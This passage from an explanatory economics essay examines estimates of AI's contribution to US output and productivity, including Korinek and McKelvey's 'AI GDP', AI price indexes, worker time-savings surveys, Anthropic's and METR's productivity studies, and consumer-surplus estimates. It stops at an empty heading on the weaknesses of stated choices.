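Imports also reduce the effect on GDP when investment falls. If companies spent $100 billion less on servers, and 80% of the servers' value came from abroad, investment would fall by $100 billion but GDP would fall by only $20 billion directly. James Knightley, chief international economist at the bank ING, told Reuters in November 2026 that falling technology shares might begin to slow AI investment later in 2027, but that a smaller drag from trade would soften the effect on growth.

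AI investment could contribute less to growth even if it keeps rising. Goldman Sachs forecasts that US AI investment will rise by 0.7% of GDP in 2027 but only 0.3% in 2028, so its contribution to growth, before subtracting imports, would be much smaller in 2028.

A slowdown in software or construction would reduce US growth more per dollar than one in servers, because more of that work takes place in the United States. The loss would be larger than this direct effect if share prices fell at the same time and wealthier households spent less. But construction workers and loans would become available to other businesses, although those businesses could take some time to start new projects.

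## Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of an "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that AI in the United States produced about $251 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of US GDP. They calculated this experimental measure, called "AI GDP", from the electricity that AI data centres use, because official statistics spread AI over many industries. AI GDP grew about 145% a year in current prices, and about 2,600% a year after they adjusted for improvements in AI models. The $251 billion is a reasonable rough estimate, but the 2,600% is much less certain because it depends on how fast the price of AI has fallen, and other researchers have found slower declines.

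Anton Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia and a fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, where Anthropic studies AI's effects on society. He joined while on leave from Virginia to lead research on how AI could change economic activity, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. He wrote the paper in his Virginia and Peterson roles. According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he did most of the work before joining Anthropic. The connection matters because Anthropic benefits if people think AI is growing very fast, but the paper states its main assumptions and readers can change them.

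### The AI island

AI GDP is calculated as if every AI data centre and research lab in the United States stood on an uninhabited island. The island buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells it AI services. It also trains new models, which it keeps as investments. AI GDP is the value of the services and the new models, minus what the island buys to produce them.

The island buys chips too, but like the server made entirely abroad, they don't change its GDP.

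AI GDP differs most from ordinary accounts in how it treats wages. Value added includes wages, but the island's workers live elsewhere, so AI GDP excludes their pay as an import. In the four-company economy, the cloud company and the lab together had $80 of value added. If both were on the island, it would sell $80 of AI services to the law firm and import $40 of labour, so its AI GDP would be $40.

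Korinek and McKelvey leave out wages to separate the value that comes from AI computation from the value that comes from human brainpower. The separation isn't complete, because AI GDP counts all of a chip's earnings as value from AI. Much of that money goes to pay back the chip's purchase price, part of which paid the engineers who designed it.

### From electricity to dollars

The calculation has six steps:

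1. Take a projection of how much electricity AI data centres use.
2. Divide it by the power that each type of chip needs, which gives hours of chip time.
3. Multiply the hours by the price of renting each type of chip.
4. Assign half of the resulting amount to training and half to inference (running finished models for users).
5. Multiply the inference half by 1.5 to estimate the value of AI services.
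6. Subtract the cost of electricity, data-centre workers, and the engineers who build and run the services.

For example, suppose a chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment together draw 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre that uses 1.4 million kilowatt-hours then supplies a million hours of chip time. At a rent of $2 an hour, that chip time is worth $2 million.

Many companies own the chips they use and pay no rent on them, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate what the rent would be. National accountants do the same for people who own their homes.

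| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of US AI computing at rental prices | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |

Computing capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. Assuming the chips ran all year, computing equal to one H100 cost about $3.87 an hour in 2023 and $2.34 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey keep the rent for each type of chip constant, so this whole decline comes from the newer chips. If actual rents fell over those years, their estimate overstates the growth in spending.

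The electricity figures come from projections that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2024, so the estimate for 2025 rests partly on a forecast. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated worldwide spending from chip sales, and they consider the two results consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage. But worldwide spending grew 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, about a tenfold increase over the two years, while US spending rose about sixfold. If both growth rates were right, the US share of the world's AI computing would have fallen by more than 40% in two years, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

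### The total for 2025

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 18.46 | 45.23 | 109.58 |
| AI services | 27.69 | 67.84 | 164.38 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Electricity | −2.31 | −5.89 | −11.90 |
| AI services labour | −1.85 | −4.52 | −10.96 |
| AI GDP | 41.93 | 102.49 | 250.72 |

For 2025, the sum is 109.58 + 164.38 − 0.38 − 11.90 − 10.96 = $250.72 billion, or 0.81% of that year's US GDP of $30.86 trillion. Juniewicz's estimate of AI data-centre investment in early 2026 was also about 0.8% of GDP, but the match is a coincidence, because that spending cancels out of AI GDP.

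The equal split between training and inference is a guess based on anecdotal evidence, but it has little effect on this total. A dollar of computing adds $1 to AI GDP if it goes to training, and $1.40 if it goes to inference ($1.50 of services minus $0.10 of labour). Anthropic used at most about a third of its computing for customers and free users in the first half of 2026. If the whole industry had used a third of its computing for inference in 2025, AI GDP would have been about $236 billion.

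The markup affects the estimate more. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 would bring AI GDP to $306 billion. Korinek and McKelvey chose 1.5 to match data on AI companies' profit margins, which were modest at the time. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on computing for paying customers, so a markup of 1.5 would probably be too low for 2026.

The $164 billion of AI services is far more than customers paid. OpenAI and Anthropic earned less than $18 billion combined in 2025, and Exponential View estimated customers' worldwide spending on generative AI at $110 billion for the twelve months to about June 2026. Part of the difference is free use, which the electricity method counts because free answers also require computing. Some of the computing probably also goes to uses that nobody buys as an AI service, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

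AI GDP values free services at what they would cost to rent. Ordinary GDP doesn't, so AI GDP includes output that GDP leaves out. AI GDP also leaves out wages that GDP includes. The 0.81% therefore compares the size of AI GDP with that of GDP, like the ratio of the labs' revenue to GDP, and is not a true share.

If nominal AI GDP grew another 145% in 2026, it would be about $610 billion, or 1.9% of US GDP. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how quickly the 2025 figure goes out of date.

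### Adjusting for quality

AI companies charge business customers by the token, which is usually a word or part of one. To measure how fast prices have fallen, Korinek and McKelvey used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The data give the lowest price in each tier of models, with tiers based on performance on standard tests called benchmarks. Within a tier, the price per token fell about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier.

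But models also write longer answers than they used to. Answers to benchmark questions grew about 2.2 times longer each year, which uses up part of the saving:

| Same level of performance | First year | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens | $10.00 | $0.29 |
| Tokens in an answer | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Price of the answer | 1 cent | 0.063 cents |

Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold in 2025. The price of an answer fell by about 94%, so each dollar bought about 16 times as many answers, and real inference output grew about 39-fold.

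Korinek and McKelvey adjust training output differently. Earlier research found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year as methods improve. The physical amount of computing also roughly tripled in 2025, so real training output rose about ninefold.

| Growth in 2025 | Current prices | Quality-adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 142% | 3,754% |
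| Training | 142% | 788% |
| Inference and training together | 142% | 2,271% |
| AI GDP | 145% | 2,658% |

The 2,271% is the simple average of the two growth rates above it, because of the assumed equal split of computing. If only a third of computing went to inference, real growth would be about 1,780%. The split therefore affects real growth much more than the total in dollars.

AI GDP grows even faster than inference and training together. Korinek and McKelvey attribute this to the island's purchases of electricity and labour, which rose more slowly than its output. The markup probably explains much of it too, because it makes inference 60% of the island's output instead of 50%, and a simple average of the inference and training growth rates with those weights is already about 2,570%.

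### $31 trillion in 2023 dollars

Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI GDP for 2025 at $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars. This is slightly more than the $30.86 trillion the entire US economy produced that year, but it doesn't mean AI was as large as the rest of the economy.

The $31.2 trillion is roughly what AI's output in 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, but nobody would have bought that much at those prices. Similarly, valuing every phone photo at the old price of film and developing would give an enormous total, but people take so many photos because each one costs almost nothing.

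The figure also depends on which year's prices are used. At 2025 prices, AI GDP was $251 billion in 2025 and about $337 million in 2023, compared with $42 billion in 2023 at that year's prices. The growth rate is the same at either year's prices. At 2023 prices, another year of growth at that rate would take AI GDP past $800 trillion in 2026, more than six times world GDP.

The current-price figure is the one to compare with the rest of the economy, because it uses the prices buyers faced when choosing between AI and everything else.

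### Other estimates of falling AI prices

The real growth rate depends mostly on the 94% fall in the price of an answer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, combined thousands of benchmark scores into one capability scale, and estimated how the price changed for a model at a fixed point on that scale. Different versions of the calculation gave declines of 29% to 59% a year.

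Almost all of the decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they replaced. An index that tracked only the price of each existing model would fall by just 7% a year. Statistical agencies often build indexes this way, so they could miss most of the improvement.

Zhu also lists earlier estimates, including one by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and others by two research teams, Gundlach and colleagues and Emberson and Roodman. The table converts them to annual rates:

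| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, per token | 97% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | The same, adjusted for longer answers | 94% |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing a task | 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark performance | 80–90% |
| OECD | Average of several kinds of AI model, adjusted for quality | 58% |
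| Zhu | All text and code models, per token | 40% |

The estimates near the top mostly follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. That price is right for customers who switch whenever something cheaper appears, but many customers don't switch. A price index for GDP should cover everything people buy, including the expensive models.

The measured price decline also depends heavily on the choice of models and dates. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest capable models, prices fell 37% or 57% a year, depending on how capable a model had to be. But for 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, the marketplace that Korinek and McKelvey used, prices fell 86% in 2025, or 95% when weighted by usage. The 97% figure may therefore be about right for OpenRouter but too high for the market as a whole.

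Zhu's main index fell about 55% in 2025 alone. Combined with the 142% rise in spending, that would mean inference output grew roughly 450% that year, rather than the 3,754% Korinek and McKelvey estimate. Even 450% may be too high, because it doesn't subtract anything for longer answers. Korinek and McKelvey expect growth to remain extraordinary even if they have somewhat overstated the improvement in quality. Growth of 450% would be extraordinary for any industry, but it is about an eighth of their figure, so they may have overstated the improvement by more than they allow for.

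### Benchmark scores and economic value

All of these price indexes rely on benchmarks, and a model that scores twice as well on a test isn't necessarily worth twice as much to a business.

The economist Timothy Taylor argues in *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that quality adjustments measure what a product can do but don't directly measure how much buyers value it. More speed and capability may be worth a lot up to some point and much less after that. Someone who uses AI to tidy up emails gains little from a model that can also solve research problems in mathematics.

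The benchmarks may also be unreliable. Zhu found signs that questions from six of them had leaked into the models' training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the index it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. The ranking of models is therefore much easier to establish than the size of the differences between them.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks, or for tasks where AI helps only slightly. In their view, the figures indicate AI's potential economic impact, but not whether businesses will use AI widely enough to achieve it. A review of their paper, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, similarly recommends treating the 2,000–2,600% growth rates as a sign of productive capacity and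 publishing a range of results for different assumptions. A range would be a clear improvement because the growth rate depends heavily on the price index.

### The effect on real US GDP

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real US GDP growth would have been at most 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every improvement in AI quality had passed directly into final output. The US economy grew about 2% in 2025, so the upper bound would put growth at about 6%. Even a sector that makes up 0.1% of GDP adds 2 points to growth if it grows 2,000%.

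However, businesses use much of AI's output as an intermediate input, and a better price index for an intermediate input doesn't by itself change real GDP. Suppose the AI in the four-company economy becomes twice as good at the same price. Adjusting for quality raises the lab's real sales from $80 to $160 and its real value added from $20 to $100. But the AI the law firm uses also counts as $160 instead of $80, so the firm's real value added falls from $220 to $140. Their combined real value added is still $240. Real GDP rises only if the law firm provides more or better legal services.

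The adjustment raises real GDP directly when households or foreign customers buy the AI, or when a company invests in a new model. Some of the 2 or 4 points could therefore be real growth that the statistics missed. The rest would be real growth only if businesses turned better AI into equally large improvements in what they sell, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody understands this step well.

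In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity growth appeared to be small. They thought that the recent pickup in productivity probably came from factors that predated generative AI, and that most companies were using AI lightly or not at all. AI may still have improved services in ways that official statistics don't capture, such as more careful legal advice for the same fee, but improvements worth 4% of GDP in one year would be hard to miss completely.

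### Comparison with semiconductors and the internet

For decades, computer chips improved enormously while their share of GDP stayed modest, because the price of a unit of computing fell almost as fast as the amount people bought rose. Official price indexes also understated how quickly chips were getting cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey see the same pattern in AI, and compare it to a country that keeps exporting more while the price it receives for each unit falls.

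Later, some economists wondered whether productivity growth only appeared to have slowed since the mid-2000s because GDP left out the value of free internet services. Two well-known studies, by Byrne and colleagues in 2016 and Syverson in 2017, concluded that the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown.

Korinek and McKelvey agree with that conclusion and don't claim that mismeasurement of AI noticeably affects GDP growth today. They think it could in future, because AI could replace workers. Chips and the internet mostly helped people do their work, so the gains were limited by how much people could do. If AI replaces workers, its price will depend less on the price of last year's AI and more on the wages of those workers. AI prices would then fall more slowly or even rise, and the growth in AI's capacity would show up in ordinary GDP.

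Some developments in 2026 fit this prediction. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate more than quadrupled over the year. But the index is imprecise over such a short period, and a shortage of chips could also have kept prices up. Rising revenue doesn't show that AI is replacing workers, since businesses also pay for tools that help their employees.

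Clark was enthusiastic about the paper in Import AI, writing that people who work on AI find it impossible to reconcile what the technology can do with an economy that looks normal. A reader replied that GDP was never meant to predict the future, and is valuable because it shows whether a predicted transformation is happening. Both can be right, since a measure of AI's capacity might give an early warning of changes in the economy, but only GDP and similar statistics can confirm them.

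### A separate AI account in official statistics

Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to build a "satellite account" for AI, a set of figures that tracks an activity across many industries without changing GDP itself. It could include spending on AI computing, the amount of computing capacity, and quality-adjusted output. They argue that governments need these figures soon, because taxes on wages supply much of their revenue and AI might reduce wages. New statistics can also take a long time to introduce, as when agencies took decades to start counting research as investment.

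The figures in current prices would be the most useful to a finance ministry, since governments collect taxes in current dollars. A 10% tax on AI services in 2025 would have raised at most $16 billion, however quickly quality-adjusted output was growing, and much less if the tax collected nothing on free services.

BEA already has satellite accounts for other subjects, including one that put the digital economy at 10% of US GDP in 2022. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, the BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain how a satellite account for AI would work. Statisticians would choose the relevant products from BEA's detailed tables of what the economy produces and uses, estimate how much of each product involves AI, and then calculate the resulting value added and employment. Unlike AI GDP, this value added would include wages, so AI's share could be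 compared with any other industry's.

Estimating how much of each product involves AI is the difficult part. BEA's tables are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they have no category that contains only AI. Highfill and colleagues suggest estimating this from chip companies' financial reports, data from private research firms, and employment in related occupations such as data science. They also warn that agencies have no price data specific to AI products, so estimates of real growth would have the same problem as AI GDP.

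BEA (2026) announced in June that it would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. The estimates will cover data-centre construction, energy use and algorithm development, so they could be much larger than AI GDP, in which new buildings and equipment cancel out. After President Trump ordered the executive branch in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", BEA began calling the AI economy the "SI economy".

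Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is planning a similar account, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The ONS has to decide, among other things, how to treat AI used in one country but owned by a company in another. Coyle and Poquiz, economists at the University of Cambridge, also identify inputs from abroad as a major gap in AI statistics. They recommend measuring the tasks that AI performs and the results, because AI can change how a business works without changing what it reports buying or selling.

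## What users of AI produce and gain beyond what they pay

In the second quarter of 2026, US workers reported that generative AI saved them about 2.2% of their working hours. If they had used all that time to produce more, the extra output would have been worth roughly $550 billion a year, about 11 times what US customers were then paying OpenAI and Anthropic. People also value uses of AI that don't add to output, such as help with a personal letter. A July 2026 survey estimated that AI as a whole was worth $183 billion a year more to its US users than they paid for it. Both figures are based on answers to hypothetical questions, so they are much less certain than the labs' revenue.

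### Hours saved at work

The figure for working hours comes from a quarterly online survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They question a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. Those who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, choosing a range from less than one hour to more than four. The economists count workers who didn't use AI as saving no time.

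| Quarter | Share of all US work hours saved |
| --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.41% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.81% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.00% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.17% |

These figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Most of the increase seems to come from more people using AI, because the time saved per user has hardly changed. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of workers used AI for their jobs in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing 2.17% by 39.2% gives savings of about 5.5% of a user's hours, if users work about as long as everyone else. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reported that the average user saved 5.4% in November 2024, or 2.2 hours of a 40-hour week.

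That is surprising, given how much AI models improved in between. New users may have less use for AI than the early ones did, which would hold down the average. The survey's top bracket, four hours or more a week, may also hide some of the improvement, because someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone whose AI agents do 30 hours of work. A fifth of users were already in that bracket in 2024.

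The savings were also almost flat between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from a few very large customers, and the survey doesn't capture software that calls Claude automatically. It therefore measures ordinary employees' use of AI better than it measures everything companies do with AI.

### From hours to output

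Suppose work that took 100 hours would have taken 102.17 hours without AI. If people spend the saved time on equally useful work, output per hour is 2.17% higher. Bick and colleagues get a smaller gain because they put the time savings into a standard model of the whole economy, along with data on hours and wages. In that model, saving 1.4% of hours in late 2024 raised productivity by 1.1%. Such models usually give less than a one-for-one gain because output also depends on machines and buildings, which don't increase when people save time. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* described a later calculation in which saving 1.6% of hours raised productivity by 1.3%, so the ratio was about 0.8 both times.

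Applying the 2024 ratio to the newest survey gives

2.17% × (1.1 ÷ 1.4) = 1.7%,

and 1.7% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2026, $32.56 trillion at an annual rate, is about $550 billion.

| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Potential extra output from time saved | $550 billion |
| US customers' payments to OpenAI and Anthropic | $48 billion |
| US customers' payments for all generative AI | $117 billion |

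The payment figures are based on the assumption that US customers account for two-thirds of both the two labs' booked revenue and Exponential View's revenue estimate for the whole industry. Anthropic's US share in 2025 was close to that, but the share for other companies is a guess. The gap between what users gain and what they pay is wide because an hour of work costs far more than an hour of AI. If a worker who earns $40 an hour saves 2.2 hours a week, that is about $380 of paid time a month, perhaps with a $20 monthly subscription.

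The payments shouldn't be added to the $550 billion, because what businesses spend on AI is an intermediate input.

The $550 billion is also the total gain since before ChatGPT, not a new gain each year. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, reported time savings rose by 0.36% of hours, which would have added about 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth.

Even that assumes people used the time they saved to get more done. In the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), Bick called the productivity gain only potential, because employers may not know that their staff are using AI, and staff may take it easier. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), which surveyed Korean workers, suggests that this happens a lot. It found that AI reduced working time by 3.8%, but the correlation between the time people saved and changes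 in their output was close to zero, and most of the gain went into leisure at work. If US workers spent half of the time they saved on leisure, the extra output would be about $275 billion instead of $550 billion.

The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out work that AI improved without making it faster, and tasks that companies automated completely, since no employee is left to report the savings. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* (2026), companies in the bank's district that used AI said it helped them produce more with the staff they had, though most were still experimenting or using it only a little. Bick expects employers to demand more from workers once they notice how much time AI saves, so the Korean result may not last.

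### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much AI speeds up the work people use it for. Workers used AI in 6.3% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026. The work they did in those hours would have taken 34% longer without it (2.17 ÷ 6.3), so AI reduced the time needed by about a quarter.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated that AI reduced the time spent on tasks by about 80%. Anthropic had Claude use 100,000 conversations from the Claude.ai chat service to estimate how long a competent professional would have needed for each task and how long the user spent. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI and cost $55 in wages.

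Anthropic estimated the gain to the whole economy by multiplying the gain on each task by that task's share of US wages and adding up the results. The gain on a task is the natural logarithm of the speedup. A task that takes 80% less time goes five times as fast, and ln 5 is 1.61. If tasks like that accounted for 11% of US wages, the total gain would be 0.11 × 1.61, or about 18%. Anthropic assumed the whole economy would take ten years to adopt AI, and calculated that labour productivity would rise by 1.8% a year.

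In Anthropic's scenario, the US would gain 1.8% of GDP, or about $600 billion, and then gain that much again every year for ten years. The survey's estimate is 1.7% for the whole period since ChatGPT appeared. But the two estimates are of different things, since Anthropic asked what would happen if everyone used the models of late 2025 for every task in its sample.

The 80% estimate is probably too high for most real work. Transcripts don't show the time users spend checking or fixing answers after they close the chat, though survey respondents can take that time into account. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at. Randomized experiments that Anthropic cited found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one found a loss, although some tested older models.

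Anthropic checked whether Claude can estimate how long a task takes. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, the correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is respectable, given that Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. But Claude tended to overestimate the times, and nobody has done a similar check for lesson plans or legal memos.

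In January, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation with a million conversations. This time it reduced the gain on each task to account for how often Claude failed at it. It also allowed for bottlenecks, the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up.

| Added to yearly labour productivity growth | Claude.ai | Businesses' direct use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original method | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
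| Corrected for failed tasks | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Corrected for failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

Bottlenecks limit the gain from AI when it speeds up only some of the tasks a job requires. Suppose someone spends 20 hours a week writing reports and 20 hours discussing them with clients, and AI makes the writing five times as fast. If every report needs its discussion, 40 hours of work now takes 24 hours, and output per hour rises 67%. The original method would give a rise of 124%, because it treats extra reports as a fairly good substitute for discussions. Anthropic's correction lies between these two cases. Anthropic also showed that the gain could exceed 2 points if workers can easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most.

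The choice of which tasks to count is a bigger problem. According to a footnote in the January report, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of the million conversations, a cutoff it chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8%. The agreement between the two original estimates is not independent support for that figure. A cutoff of 15 conversations would have given about 5 points a year. The method assumes that every task in the sample will speed up throughout the economy, so a larger sample includes more tasks and gives a higher estimate, even if nobody has changed how they work. The corrected figures of 0.6 to 0.8 points are more plausible, but they depend on the same 200-conversation cutoff.

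Anthropic (2026) reported that by June people were increasingly using Claude as an agent to carry out long tasks, and that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI.

### METR's trials with software developers

Software developers contributed 19% of the gain in Anthropic's original estimate, more than any other occupation. The best experimental evidence is also on developers, and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had substantially overestimated how much AI would speed them up.

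This casts doubt on surveys of time savings, which also ask people to imagine doing the same work without AI. The developers were professionals working on code they knew well, yet they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Office workers may not make the same mistake. An experienced programmer may gain less from AI than someone writing an unfamiliar kind of letter, and the developers were using the tools of early 2025.

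METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

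METR considers the second trial's results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. If a developer had five tasks that AI shortened from 20 hours to two, and five for which it made no difference, but submitted only the second five, the trial would show no time saved.

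METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have contributed. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running. By then AI was useful enough to spoil an experiment that depended on people being willing to work without it.

Evidence from 2026 points to larger gains, although it comes from weaker methods. METR surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. They said AI made them three times as fast at the median, but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People often use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, so the increase in speed overstates the gain in value.

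Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, AI coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve overall. Others at METR disagree, and AI often writes longer code than a person would. Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI.

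AI therefore no longer slows programmers down as it did in the early-2025 trial, at least at the companies that build it. But the trial is still a good reason to be careful with estimates that rely on what people say they saved.

### US productivity statistics

Official labour productivity figures avoid this problem because they divide recorded output by hours worked. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) reports that productivity has been notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, about when ChatGPT came out.

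GDP gives a rough indication of US productivity growth in 2026. BEA's latest annualized growth rates for the four quarters to September 2026 are 0.5%, 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%, so real GDP rose about 2.4% over that year. Output per hour across the whole economy rose by the same amount if total hours stayed the same, and by less if they increased. A 2.4% rise would be good but not unusual, since US productivity growth has averaged 2.1% since 1947.

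AI's effect is hard to detect in numbers like these because it is expected to be small. The time-savings survey implies about 0.3 percentage points of growth in the latest year, while productivity growth changed by 0.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. A revision to one quarter's GDP growth can be larger than either figure.

Other changes raised measured productivity at the same time. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* pointed to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from less productive sectors such as farming and construction. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100,000 a year and another ten each produce $50,000. If those ten leave, average output rises from $95,000 to $100,000, or about 5%, although the country produces less. The AI investment boom can also raise productivity, since data centres produce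 a lot of computing with few workers, even if their customers aren't getting more done.

Çakır Melek and Miller found that industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, but that AI use explained little of the overall improvement. Most of the gains came from a small set of industries. Faster growth may also have led to more AI use, rather than the other way around, because companies in fast-growing industries have more money to spend on new technology.

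Company executives mostly talk about gains they expect from AI, not gains they have already made. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed used AI to search about 490,000 transcripts of US companies' earnings calls. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fed study* that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity described expected gains. Serdar Ozkan, one of the researchers, suggested that some real gains may be invisible because whatever AI makes abundant also becomes cheap. For example, if anyone can produce marketing material with a keystroke, companies can't charge much for it.

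Ozkan's explanation works best for output in current prices. Real GDP leaves out the gain only if statisticians miss the fall in price, or if a business uses AI for its own advertising and sells no more as a result. Statisticians can easily miss a fall in price for services that vary as much as marketing does.

The figures for 2023 to 2026 show no clear jump, which rules out a gain of several percent a year across the whole economy, since that would have been hard to miss. They are consistent with a gain of a few tenths of a point a year, which is what the time-savings survey suggests.

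### The payment people would need to give up AI

GDP leaves out most of what someone gains from a free chatbot. Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford tried to measure this gain as consumer surplus, the most someone would pay for a product minus its price. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot has a monthly surplus of $30 if it costs $20 and $50 if it is free.

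They asked people who used generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for one month in return for a payment, and varied the amount from person to person. Someone who refuses $20 must value a month of AI at more than $20. The smallest payment a person would accept measures their surplus without any need to subtract the price, because a person who gives up AI also stops paying for it. The subscriber in the example would lose $50 of value but save $20, so a payment of $30 would be just enough.

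Collis gave the share of users who preferred to keep AI at each price. The last column shows how much each step up from the previous payment adds to the average value of a month of AI:

| Payment offered | Users who kept AI | Added to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.80 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.10 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.90 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.80 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.30 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.60 |
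| $400 | 12.2% | $49.60 |

The average value is the area under the curve that these points make. Between $55 and $150, for example, about 28% of users would refuse any given payment, so this $95 range adds 0.28 × $95, or about $27, to the average. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from 100% at $0 and counting nothing above $400, gives $98 a month, the same as the published average. The total is then

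82.3 million users × $98 × 12 months = $97 billion a year.

*The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson comparing this $97 billion with the roughly $7 billion in US revenue that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from their generative AI products in 2024. Collis concluded that consumers received about 93% of the gains ($97 billion out of $104 billion). This calculation counts all of the companies' revenue as gain without subtracting their large costs, so the consumers' share was probably even higher.

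A newer paper, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, compares surveys from July 2025 and March 2026:

| | Adult users | Average value per month | Median value per month | Surplus per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 98 million | $98 | $3.40 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $11.40 | $172 billion |

The average for July 2025 is $98, the same as in the estimate for 2024. The $97 billion therefore seems to combine what people said in 2025 with the number of users in late 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also gives $172 billion, but it starts from a lower number for 2025. It therefore puts growth at 54%, compared with 48% from the paper's figures. The latest estimate, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026.

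### Weaknesses of stated choices

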